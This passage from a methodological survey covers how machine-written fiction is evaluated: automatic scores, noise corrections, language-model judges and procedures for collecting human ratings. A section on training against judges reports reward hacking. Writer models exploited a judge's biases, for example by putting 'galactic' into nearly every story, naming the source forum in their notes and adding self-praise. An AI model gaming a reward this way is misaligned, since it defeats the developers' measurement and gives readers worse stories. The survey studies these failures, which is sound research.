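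The positive correlation for WritingPrompts also conflicts with the mostly negative correlations that Tutone and colleagues found for human stories from the same forum. Chen and colleagues chose half their stories from those with at least 50 upvotes and half from those with none, while Tutone and colleagues chose theirs at random. The readers differed too, and perplexity depends on the model that calculates it. The correlations are so weak that any of these differences might reverse the sign.

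Variety scores have a similar problem. In *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 write stories with seven settings of nucleus sampling, from always choosing the most probable token to drawing from all of them. Five raters judged each of 100 stories per setting for interestingness, coherence, fluency and relevance.

Across the seven settings, variety of wording had a rank correlation of 0.75 with interestingness but no more than 0.5 with the other three ratings. A measure of variety in meaning did not correlate well with any of the four ratings. Even the 0.75 is weak evidence for the score, because variety of wording rose every time DeLucia and colleagues let the model choose from more tokens, and any other measure that rose at every step would have had the same rank correlation. Interestingness peaked when the model drew from tokens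 covering 90 per cent of the probability, then fell while variety of wording kept rising.

### How much noisy ratings could explain

The main objection to these tests is that the ratings are noisy. If three readers disagree about a story, their average rating depends partly on which three read it, and no automatic score could predict that. A low correlation might therefore be due to noise in the ratings and not to the score.

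The objection is correct in principle, and one can estimate the size of the effect. Suppose that a story's average rating is the rating a very large group of similar readers would give, plus a random error. The error increases the spread of the ratings but is unrelated to the automatic score, so it lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings)

If the reliability is 0.36, even a perfect score would reach only 0.6. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904 that reverses this effect. In the general form given by Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, it is

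corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the score)

Most automatic scores give the same result every time, so their reliability is 1 and only the ratings matter. Applied to the best scores for single stories in HANNA, the correction gives these results:

| Criterion | Observed | Highest possible | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
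| Coherence | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Empathy | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Surprise | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Engagement | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Noise could thus explain between a third and a half of the gap between these scores' correlations and a perfect one, so the uncorrected figures understate the best scores' performance. But these are the best of 72 scores, and a corrected correlation of 0.62 still leaves more than 60 per cent of the variation in surprise unexplained.

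The corrected figures are also rough. The reliability for coherence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.48. A reliability of 0.48 gives a corrected correlation of 0.55, but 0.10 gives 1.20, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. The correction doesn't change the order of the automatic scores, because it adjusts all their correlations for the same ratings.

Tutone and colleagues report no reliability for their ratings, but it can be guessed from HANNA's. If their readers agreed about as well as HANNA's, an average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability between about 0.22 and 0.48. Correcting for this would change perplexity's correlation with effectiveness from −0.23 to between −0.33 and −0.49, which is no longer negligible. The Creativity Index's correlation with creativity would rise only from 0.07 to between 0.10 and 0.15.

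Agreement may well have been lower than in HANNA, since the stories were probably more alike in quality. But for the Creativity Index to have a true correlation of 0.5 with creativity, the reliability of the ratings would have to be about 0.02, which would make them almost pure noise. Chance matters more, because with 200 stories the observed correlation could plausibly have been as high as 0.21. Correcting that for a reliability of 0.22 would give about 0.44. Noisy ratings and chance together could therefore hide a moderate relationship, though it would take a good deal of both.

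Another way to test the objection is to check whether another score predicts the same ratings well. Chen and colleagues trained a model on pairs of stories with many and few upvotes. For the human stories from WritingPrompts, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with readers' ratings, compared with 0.18 for perplexity. The noise in those ratings must therefore allow correlations of at least about 0.58, so correcting for it could hardly raise perplexity's correlation above 0.18 / 0.58, or 0.31. Eight people had rated each story, and the researchers had kept the stories on which raters differed least. For the scary stories, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.71, so perplexity might be a fairly good guide there.

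Noise can also make an automatic judgement look better than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Beyond correlation*, using tasks other than fiction. In one task, five people and Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) each judged whether one sentence followed from another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people themselves.

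That makes the model look as good as a person. But when Elangovan and colleagues kept only the items on which all five people agreed, the model's agreement with them was 0.83. People's agreement on those items is 1 by definition, so disagreement among them can't explain the model's remaining errors. Ratings of summaries on a scale from 1 to 5 showed the same pattern. Researchers could check in the same way whether a score still fails on stories that readers agree about.

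Noise in the ratings matters much less when comparing systems. Each system in HANNA has 288 ratings per criterion, so most of the random error averages out. The small number of systems is a bigger problem, and correcting for noisy ratings doesn't solve it.

Anyone who publishes a corrected correlation should also publish the observed correlation and the reliabilities used to correct it, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does. The correction treats every disagreement between readers as error, although some disagreements reflect differences in taste. If one reader loves a ghost story and another finds it silly, neither has made a mistake. Even a score that perfectly matched the average rating from a thousand readers could be a poor guide to what either of these two would enjoy.

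## Language models as judges of fiction

Perplexity, word overlap and the other scores discussed so far each measure a fixed property of a text. A model judge is more flexible because a developer can describe the quality to be judged in ordinary words and get an answer in seconds. The answer is still a proxy for readers' judgement and needs the same checks as any other automatic score.

### Three kinds of judge

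The simplest kind of judge gives each story a mark. In *LLM Review* (2026), for example, GPT-4o (2024) marks science fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five aspects, including character depth and speculative logic. Marks are convenient, but two stories can easily get the same mark.

A judge can also read two stories and choose the better one. This forces a decision between stories that would have received the same mark, but the choice may depend on which story comes first.

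Both methods rely on a prompt. A developer can instead train a judge on choices that readers have already made. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, the judge gives each story a score r, and the predicted chance that readers prefer story x to story y is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_x − r_y)))

If x scores 1.2 and y scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that readers choose x is 0.69. The penalty during training is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if readers chose x, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if they chose y. Training adjusts the judge to lower the average penalty over thousands of pairs. Only differences between scores affect the prediction, so a single score of 12 can't be interpreted on its own.

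### A prompt and its output

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, published six prompts for choosing between two stories. One of them works like this:

1. It tells the model to evaluate two pieces of creative writing, A and B.
2. It lists five qualities to compare: imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight. Each has a short definition, such as "dramatic interest and conflict" for tension.
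3. It tells the model to write a brief comparison, followed by a line with the preferred letter.
4. A program reads the letter and checks it against the readers' choice.
5. The program swaps the two stories and repeats the test.

Suppose A is a story about a lighthouse keeper's broken lamp and B is about the keeper's drowned brother. The model might judge B to have more tension and pick it. After the swap, the brother story is A, so a consistent judge should now pick A. If the judge picks B again, it is reacting to position, and its written comparison will probably include praise for the lamp story it rejected the first time. Fein and colleagues average the results from both orders, so a judge that always picks B is right exactly half the time.

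Three of the six prompts instead ask which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. A judge could predict those upvotes well and still be a poor guide to what other readers consider good.

The wording of the question can change a model's choice. Nik Khah and Bahreini had small models from the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every model passed when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", none of the models with further training passed, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. Larger models may well avoid this mistake, but the test is easy enough to run on any judge.

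### Predicting readers' choices

LitBench tests judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. The two stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with clearly more upvotes counts as the readers' choice. Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which that story was newer, so it hadn't had longer to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs for length, because the more popular story was longer in 65 per cent of pairs before balancing.

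Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) was the best prompted judge, choosing the more popular story 73 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B (2024), a much smaller model, did so 58 per cent of the time. After training on 43,827 older pairs of stories, a Llama model of the same size reached 78 per cent. Training on the preferences of relevant readers can therefore make a small model a better judge than a much larger one.

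*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced StoryRMB, a newer test in which a judge has to pick the best of four stories. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared.

| Test | Size | Right by guessing | Best prompted judge | Best trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 2,480 pairs | 50% | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 78% |
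| StoryRMB | 1,133 sets of four | 25% | 66.3% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.0% |
| Screenwriters' choices | 500 pairs | 50% | 62.0% (Claude Sonnet 4, 2025) | 68.3% |

The trained judge did best in each test. The screenwriter figures are based on 500 pairs and have a margin of error of about four points. None of the prompted judges is among the strongest models of late 2026.

The StoryRMB result is harder to interpret because many of the answers counted as correct began as votes by four language models. People then checked the rankings, and ranked the stories themselves where the models strongly disagreed. Someone checking a proposed ranking may accept an order they wouldn't have chosen themselves, which would favour judges that resemble the four models.

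The 78 per cent accuracy would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often readers agree with each other. Fein and colleagues give no such figure for the Reddit pairs, but they tested their judge with new readers. GPT-4.1 (2025) and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained judge picked the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 people, from a group of 46, then compared each pair. They chose the story judged best 57 per cent of the time and the one judged worst 41 per cent.

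The judge's favourites won 57 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs. But 57 per cent is low for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Either the stories were similar in quality, or much of what the judge had learned about popular Reddit stories didn't apply to machine-written ones.

### Explanations

A prompted judge usually explains its verdict, which makes the verdict seem more trustworthy than a bare number. Fein and colleagues found that most features of the explanations had little relation to whether the verdict was correct. The main exception was discussion of plot, which raised the share of correct verdicts by about 15 percentage points. Training a judge to write an explanation before its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent.

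Li and colleagues got the opposite result. Their judge, which writes an explanation first, agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 54.1 per cent for a judge that gave only a score. They had just over 4,000 pairs with human choices, about a tenth of LitBench's training set, so learning from another model's written comparisons may have helped more. The readers and training methods also differed, so it's hard to be sure.

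Neither study shows that a judge's explanation gives the real reason for its verdict. One could test this by removing the feature the judge praised, such as a twist ending, and checking whether its preference changes.

### Single stories and whole systems

For single stories, a good model judge can agree with the consensus about as closely as another reader would. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people rated 200 stories for qualities such as completeness and logic. Gemini 3 Flash's (2025) ratings correlated with the median of the three at 0.44 (average rank correlation), compared with 0.40 between a typical rater and the other two. The comparison slightly favours the model, because three ratings make a more stable target than two. A correlation of 0.44 still allows many disagreements, and two smaller models did worse, at 0.25 and 0.30.

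When a judge compares whole systems, its mistakes about single stories cancel out only if they are roughly random. If a judge consistently overrates one system's style, adding more stories only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Judges do seem to favour machine-written prose, as Tutone and colleagues found with theirs. On StoryRMB, existing judges were much less accurate when a person wrote the preferred story than when models wrote all four stories. Xia and colleagues trained a judge that did better than these when the preferred story was by a person, but about 30,000 of its 100,000 training pairs set a human story against a model's deliberately flawed rewrite, so it may have learned partly to recognise human writing.

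Newer models can also prefer machine-written text. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol compared sections of academic papers written by experts with versions written by the same two models. They preferred the machine-written version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The texts weren't fiction, and the comparison assumes that the experts wrote better, but the results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

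### Reasoning and psychological depth

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how far a carefully tested judge can depart from readers. It compares models trained to reason at length before answering with models without this training. GPT-5 (2025) was paired with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) with DeepSeek-V3 (2024). All four wrote stories of about 500 words for the same 20 prompts, with GPT-5 run at two settings for how much it reasoned. This produced 60 pairs of stories.

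Seven students of English and psychology read every pair blind. They chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion provoked and narrative complexity.

The judge was an ensemble (a combination of several judges). The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B (both 2024) and Qwen3.5-397B (2026) with various prompts on an older set of 97 stories that readers had rated. For each quality, they kept the version that best matched the readers' ratings. The ensemble scored each new story from 1 to 5 on every quality, and the story with the higher average won.

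| Pairs | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns count different things, so the contrast looks somewhat larger than it is. If 60 per cent of readers had preferred GPT-5 in every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would have chosen GPT-5 every time. A judge that correctly identified a small but consistent advantage could therefore have produced the results in the first two rows.

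The judge's result in the DeepSeek row is harder to excuse. Readers leaned slightly towards V3, though with so few readers and pairs they may have had no real preference. The judge chose R1 in 19 of the 20 pairs, but it scored R1 only 0.21 points higher on average on the five-point scale, so counting wins made a small difference look large.

Any two readers made the same overall choice in only 51.9 per cent of pairs of stories, barely more than chance. If a share p of readers prefers the more popular story in a pair, two readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.519 gives a p of about 0.60, so even a perfect judge of majority taste could match at most about 60 per cent of individual votes. Reporting only the judge's 98.3 per cent hides nearly all of this disagreement among readers.

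Familiarity does not seem to explain the judge's preference for the reasoning models' stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which language-model judges were more generous than people towards predictable text, which has low perplexity. But the reasoning model's story had the higher perplexity in all 60 pairs, as measured by Llama 3.1 70B, one of the ensemble's own models. Average perplexity was 16.3 for GPT-5 against 9.5 for GPT-4o, and 8.9 for R1 against 5.1 for V3.

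This is a strong argument against a simple preference for predictable text. It doesn't show that the judge liked unpredictability, because the reasoning models' stories differed in many other ways. Perplexity could also miss a familiar plot or type of ending. But Nik Khah and Bahreini's own experiment also counts against a simple preference for predictability. Further training made their small models write more predictably but barely increased their preference for predictable stories as judges, although it did make them more sensitive to the length and order of the stories.

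Sentence length explains some of the preference. The judge gave higher marks to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. However, R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost the same length, so something else must explain the judge's preference for R1.

The ensemble had looked reliable beforehand because its scores had a rank correlation of 0.644 with readers' average ratings of the older stories. The researchers had used the same ratings to choose its parts, so they consider this figure optimistic. The older collection also mixed human stories with stories by much weaker models from around 2023. Detecting such large differences in quality was a poor test of the ensemble's ability to choose between two competent stories.

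### When the judge's mark becomes the target

Developers also use judges to train models that write fiction. In a common method, the writer model produces a group of stories for one prompt and the judge scores them. Training then makes stories that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Over many rounds, the writer model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, without any input from human readers.

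A small bias in a judge does much more harm in training than in ranking. Suppose a judge scores stories set in space slightly too high. When it ranks existing stories, this changes the result only for close pairs. When its scores are used to train a writing model, space stories beat the average slightly more often, so the model writes more of them with each round.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report a very similar result in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They used the trained LitBench judge to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026) for 200 rounds, and the judge's scores for the model's stories kept rising. On a separate creative writing test marked out of 100, the model peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also named the Reddit forum the prompts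 came from in its working notes 59 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent.

Their remedy was to have another model, GLM 5.2 (2026), look for bad habits in the stories every five rounds and write a penalty for each. The new target was

reward = judge's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

The penalties covered faults such as overlong sentimental endings, sceptics who change their minds at once and plots that escalate to a cosmic scale. With these penalties, the writer's score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5. However, GLM 5.2 also marked the separate test, so the writer may have improved partly by avoiding what that particular model marks down. No readers checked the stories.

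Correcting the judge may not solve the problem either. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, Baldo and colleagues retrained the judge on examples of the faults they had found, but the writer then mostly exploited different ones.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes judges that also reward material outside the story, in which writers praise or justify their own work. A writer trained with a judge that gave single scores produced about seven times as much of this material as the study's own model, and its answers were 45 per cent longer.

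Li and colleagues used their judge to train a writer based on a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, then asked annotators to compare its stories with others for 300 new prompts. The annotators preferred the trained writer to the version before this training in 72.4 per cent of comparisons, preferred the earlier version in 17.5 per cent and called the rest ties. They also preferred the trained writer to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), by 59.1 per cent to 25.4 per cent.

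The quality of the judge mattered. Li and colleagues trained another writer in the same way, but with the judge that had matched screenwriters only 54.1 per cent of the time. The writer trained with the better judge beat this one in 62.7 per cent of comparisons.

Training against a judge can therefore improve readers' opinions of a model's stories, at least for a while. Li and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show whether those opinions had peaked earlier or would have fallen with more training. To find out, researchers would need to collect readers' ratings at several points during training.

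### When to rely on a model judge

Using a model judge is defensible once it has been tested on the kind of text it will judge and against the kind of reader whose opinions it is meant to predict. The LitBench judge learned from Reddit users' votes on human-written stories, which gives a publisher little evidence of how well it would predict critics' opinions of machine-written ones. The psychological-depth judge had passed a test on older stories, but that wasn't enough to justify using it on stories by newer models.

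A reasonable test of a language model judge would use pairs of stories from the systems under comparison and readers like the intended audience. Some of the pairs should be kept out of choosing the prompt and training the judge. With 100 of these held-out pairs, 65 per cent agreement between the judge and readers has a margin of error of about nine points, so a small test can identify a useless judge but can't show which of two decent judges is better. The evaluator should also report how often readers agree with each other, and check whether the judge's errors favour one of the systems.

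In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), Li, Kapadia and colleagues had ten people rate the suspense or humour of stories as they unfolded, and compared their ratings with marks from 0 to 100 given by GPT-5.4-mini (2026). A difference of less than 10 points between two of the model's marks did little to predict which passage readers would rate higher.

The researchers then used the model's marks to compare several ways of generating stories, because readers disagreed so much that a direct comparison using their ratings would have been too expensive. But the researchers' own method also used GPT-5.4-mini to choose the best of six drafts of each passage, so some of its advantage in that model's marks would have appeared even if readers had noticed no difference.

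## How readers' judgements are collected

A test of an automatic score or a model judge can only be as good as the readers' judgements behind it. Collecting those judgements involves choosing texts, finding readers, instructing them and deciding what to ask. A mistake at any of these steps can make two systems appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference.

### Choosing and matching the texts

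A study needs enough texts as well as enough readers. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, had 20 people read three stories, one of them by a renowned Italian author. More readers would measure opinion of those three stories more precisely, but with only one story by a person, nobody could tell whether readers were reacting to human writing in general or to that particular story. Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, used 25 Japanese stories to reduce this risk.

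The texts should also share a prompt, or one system may be rated higher only because its subjects were more exciting. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) started from 12 stories in *The New Yorker*. They gave GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 (both 2023) a one-sentence summary of each plot and asked for a story of similar length. This produced 12 groups of four stories, each with one original and three machine-written versions. Marco and colleagues later scored the same 48 stories for coherence. Because the plots came from the magazine, the comparison tests the models' storytelling more than their ability to invent plots.

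Stories also need to be similar in length, because readers may prefer a longer one simply for its extra detail. The models' first drafts were often 20 to 50 per cent too short, so Chakrabarty and colleagues had the models expand each story, in up to 20 rounds, until it came within 200 words of the original. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, instead cut stories by people and by GPT-2 (2019) to at most 150 words. Repeated expansion can add padding, and a story cut off at 150 words may have no ending to judge.

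### Finding, instructing and paying readers

Many researchers recruit crowd workers, often through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for small payments. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used this site to evaluate stories, puns and similar writing. The researchers didn't report the qualifications workers needed in 32 of the papers, the pay in 35, or the number of raters in 14.

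Such details can change the result. In Karpinska and colleagues' own experiments, workers from countries where English is not the main language gave human-written stories an average of 3.45 out of 5 for coherence. Equally qualified workers from English-speaking countries gave the same stories averages between 3.92 and 4.11. A language requirement helps prevent low ratings caused by a reader's trouble with English rather than a fault in the story.

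Clear instructions help keep readers from using the same word in different senses. When Meister and colleagues tested locally typical sampling, they told raters what kind of text deserved each mark and showed them examples. Practice also helps. English teachers hired by Karpinska and colleagues said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their marks settled, while most crowd workers rate only one or two.

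Randomising the order of the stories guards against fatigue and against contrast, which makes an average story look better after a terrible one. Karpinska and colleagues' teachers rated all the human stories first and the machine stories a week later, so a change in their standards could have looked like a difference in quality. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), teachers rated the machine stories before the human ones, and in a second round three other teachers rated both kinds in random order. Researchers usually also hide who wrote each story, because knowing that a machine wrote a text can lower readers' opinion of it.

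Attention checks are meant to catch people who answer without reading. *COMPASS* (2022) cites an experiment in which crowd workers did little better than guessing on a hidden check question. Timing is another check, but Mechanical Turk's records can overstate reading time because workers open several tasks at once. One worker appeared to spend six minutes on each story but typically took 13 seconds. On average, 42 per cent of the ratings in Karpinska and colleagues' experiments came from workers with a median time under 40 seconds. On one day, leaving these workers out raised the average coherence rating of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33.

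Fair pay gives readers less reason to rush, although payment per story still rewards speed. Careful readers may cost less than researchers expect. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with teachers whom the researchers knew, and $262.50 with teachers from a freelance site. Crowd workers may now also submit a language model's opinion instead of their own. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers used language models for their tasks.

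### How procedure changes the result

Karpinska and colleagues asked crowd workers and teachers to rate the same 200 human stories and 200 GPT-2 stories on a scale of 1 to 5. In one set-up, each crowd worker saw only human stories or only machine stories. In another, workers saw a human story and a machine story side by side. The three human figures in the top row come from ratings collected on three days, with different workers each day.

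| Raters | Coherence, human / GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, human / GPT-2 | Enjoyment, human / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one kind only | 4.11, 3.92, 4.05 / 3.82 | 3.71, 3.71, 3.46 / 3.44 | 3.37, 3.73, 3.42 / 3.42 |
| Crowd workers, side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

When each crowd worker saw only one kind of story, their ratings showed no consistent difference between human and GPT-2 stories. Workers rated the human stories slightly less enjoyable than GPT-2's on the first day and slightly more enjoyable on the second. When workers saw both kinds side by side, the difference was clear for everything in the table.

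The teachers saw the difference between human stories and GPT-2's even though they rated the two kinds separately. Their expertise may explain much of this, but they had also rated 200 human stories before they reached GPT-2's, so they could compare the two. The crowd workers in the top row had no such comparison. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the teachers' training from that of their experience with the task.

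Brief training seems to do little to help crowd workers tell machine-written text from human writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 workers to judge whether people or machines had written short stories, news articles and recipes. The workers were right 58 per cent of the time for GPT-2 and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, for GPT-3 (2020). Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of training on new workers. Accuracy on GPT-3 rose to 52 per cent with written advice, 53 per cent with practice on pairs of texts, and 55 per cent with practice on three single texts with the answers explained.

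For a study of literary quality, the reasons workers gave for their guesses are more useful than their accuracy. Without training, about 47 per cent of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25 per cent concerned content. After practice on single texts, 33 per cent concerned form and 50 per cent concerned content. The training barely improved the workers' guesses, but it changed what they paid attention to.

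### What to ask

The question determines what kind of answer readers can give. The examples in this table are invented.

| Format | Example | Main cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | How good is the story, from 1 to 7? | Little beyond the reading | Why the reader gave that mark |
| Separate qualities | How coherent is it, from 1 to 5? | More effort per story, and practice with the scale | Some independence, since a reader who likes a story may raise every mark |
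| Yes-or-no tests | Does the ending feel earned? | Many questions per story | Degree, since a near miss counts as a failure |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two is better? | Two texts per answer, and 45 pairs for ten systems | Level, since both may be bad |
| Ranking | Put these four in order. | Keeping all four in mind | The size of the gaps |
| Questions about events | Did the keeper know about the letter? | New questions for every story | Almost everything except whether the story makes sense |

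Ranking is efficient. One ranking of four stories settles six pairs after four readings, whereas separate comparisons of the same pairs would involve twelve.

The wording of the question matters even when readers give only a single overall mark. In *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng found that readers' judgements of creativity depended mainly on novelty, while enjoyment depended on emotional resonance. Stories written only for novelty seemed more creative but could be less satisfying. A study that asks which story is "more creative" may therefore favour a system whose stories people enjoy less.

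Asking about each quality separately avoids this confusion but tires readers. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) gives this fatigue as the reason for asking only for an overall preference. Other studies still use rating scales. In the 2026 study that compared readers' suspense ratings with a model's marks, Li and colleagues also had three people rate each continuation on HANNA's six criteria. They changed the wording so that raters judged relevance to the story's opening, and they did not show a human story for comparison. Without one, raters may have found it harder to settle on a standard, given what Karpinska and colleagues found.

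### Fourteen yes-or-no tests

*Art or Artifice?* gives the most detailed example of a rubric, a fixed list of questions for judging a text. Eight people who write fiction or teach or study creative writing proposed 126 measures under four headings from the Torrance test, a psychological test of creativity: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Chakrabarty and colleagues merged the proposals into 14 questions.

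Ten other experts then applied the questions to the 48 stories. They were university teachers of creative writing, literary agents, and writers with a postgraduate degree in fiction or poetry. Three experts read each group of four stories in shuffled order, without the authors' names, and explained every answer. None of them had read the stories before, and they were told not to use search engines. The work took 2 to 2.5 hours and paid $80 per group.

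The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, with the questions in shortened form. Each percentage comes from 36 answers. Agreement is measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluency** | | | | | |
| Does the story speed up and slow down well? | 8.3 | 52.8 | 61.1 | 94.4 | 0.39 |
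| Does it balance scenes and summary? | 8.3 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 0.27 |
| Does it use metaphor, idiom or allusion skilfully? | 5.6 | 36.1 | 13.9 | 88.9 | 0.37 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 8.3 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 91.7 | 0.48 |
| Do the parts make a satisfying whole? | 22.2 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 91.7 | 0.27 |
| **Flexibility** | | | | | |
| Are varied viewpoints, even unlikeable ones, convincing? | 8.3 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 72.2 | 0.44 |
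| Does it balance inner life and outward action? | 16.7 | 19.4 | 36.1 | 91.7 | 0.32 |
| Are its turns both surprising and fitting? | 11.1 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 88.9 | 0.39 |
| **Originality** | | | | | |
| Would an average reader get an original idea from it? | 0.0 | 19.4 | 11.1 | 75.0 | 0.66 |
| Is it free of clichés? | 2.8 | 44.4 | 19.4 | 91.7 | 0.40 |
| Is its form original? | 2.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 63.9 | 0.41 |
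| **Elaboration** | | | | | |
| Do sensory details make its world believable? | 16.7 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 94.4 | 0.33 |
| Is there meaning below the surface? | 2.8 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 0.66 |
| Is each character as complex as the story needs? | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 61.1 | 0.31 |
| **Average** | 8.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 84.7 | 0.41 |

On average, a magazine story passed 11.9 of the 14 tests, compared with 4.2 for Claude 1.3, 3.9 for GPT-4 and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. The gap between the magazine's stories and the best model's was smallest for pacing and largest for meaning below the surface. One expert complained that characters in the machine stories over-explained their feelings. When the experts ranked each group, they put the magazine's story first 89 per cent of the time. These figures describe models from 2022 and 2023, so they are not a sound basis for judging a model from late 2026.

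The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests but much more on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69). Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend using all 14 tests together. But the magazine's stories and the machine-written ones differed so much in quality that experts could have reached a high correlation just by telling the two groups apart. Agreement might be much lower among stories of similar quality. Hiding the authors' names also did not work very well, since the experts attributed over 80 per cent of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to AI.

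The total also depends on taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the people who proposed the measures came mostly from "highbrow" Western literary fiction. A gripping thriller told from one viewpoint in a conventional form could fail two tests without being any worse for it, and those failures would lower its total as much as an incoherent plot and a bad ending would.

### The Psychological Depth Scale

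Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, ask instead about a story's effect on the reader. They collected 143 criteria from 95 articles and books and merged them into five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, each of which readers rate from 1 to 5. The study of reasoning models in the previous section later used the same five qualities, and took its older set of 97 stories from this paper.

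Harel-Canada and colleagues selected five students of English or psychology from 47 applicants to be the readers. The students got a tutorial, worked through the stories in batches of 20 to limit fatigue, and earned $100 each for about 7.8 hours. Their agreement was high, with an average Krippendorff's alpha (another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.72. Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers did not get above 0.27 on any quality.

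Selection and training probably helped readers agree, but so did the choice of stories, whose sources ranged from a small Llama 2 model (2023) to GPT-4 and popular human writers. Readers agree more easily about stories that differ so much. In the study of reasoning models, which compared stories by newer models, readers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

GPT-4 did far better here than in *Art or Artifice?*. Its stories scored significantly higher than popular human-written ones for empathy and narrative complexity, with no clear difference for the other three qualities. However, the human stories came from Reddit rather than *The New Yorker*. The stories were also shorter, averaging about 450 words against 1,400, and Harel-Canada and colleagues had developed special prompts to get psychologically deep stories from the models. The two results are compatible, because a 2023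 model could write a short piece as moving as popular Reddit stories and still fall well short of a professional writer over several pages.

### Ranking four endings

Asano and Bastos ran their experiment in the summer of 2024 with 58 readers, most of whom had a background in Japanese literature or creative writing. For each of the 25 stories, readers saw a human-written opening and four endings in random order, and ranked the endings from best to worst. An ending got 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last. The table shows each type's average total per reader and the average rank this implies. If readers had ranked at random, the average rank would be 2.5.

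| Ending | Average total | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and the author together | 145.0 | 2.40 |
| The author's original | 139.6 | 2.47 |
| ChatGPT-4 with a detailed prompt | 134.6 | 2.54 |
| ChatGPT-4 with a minimal prompt | 130.7 | 2.59 |

Expressing the differences as ranks shows how small they are. Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was clearly significant. How well a type of ending did depended much more on the individual story than on who or what wrote the ending.

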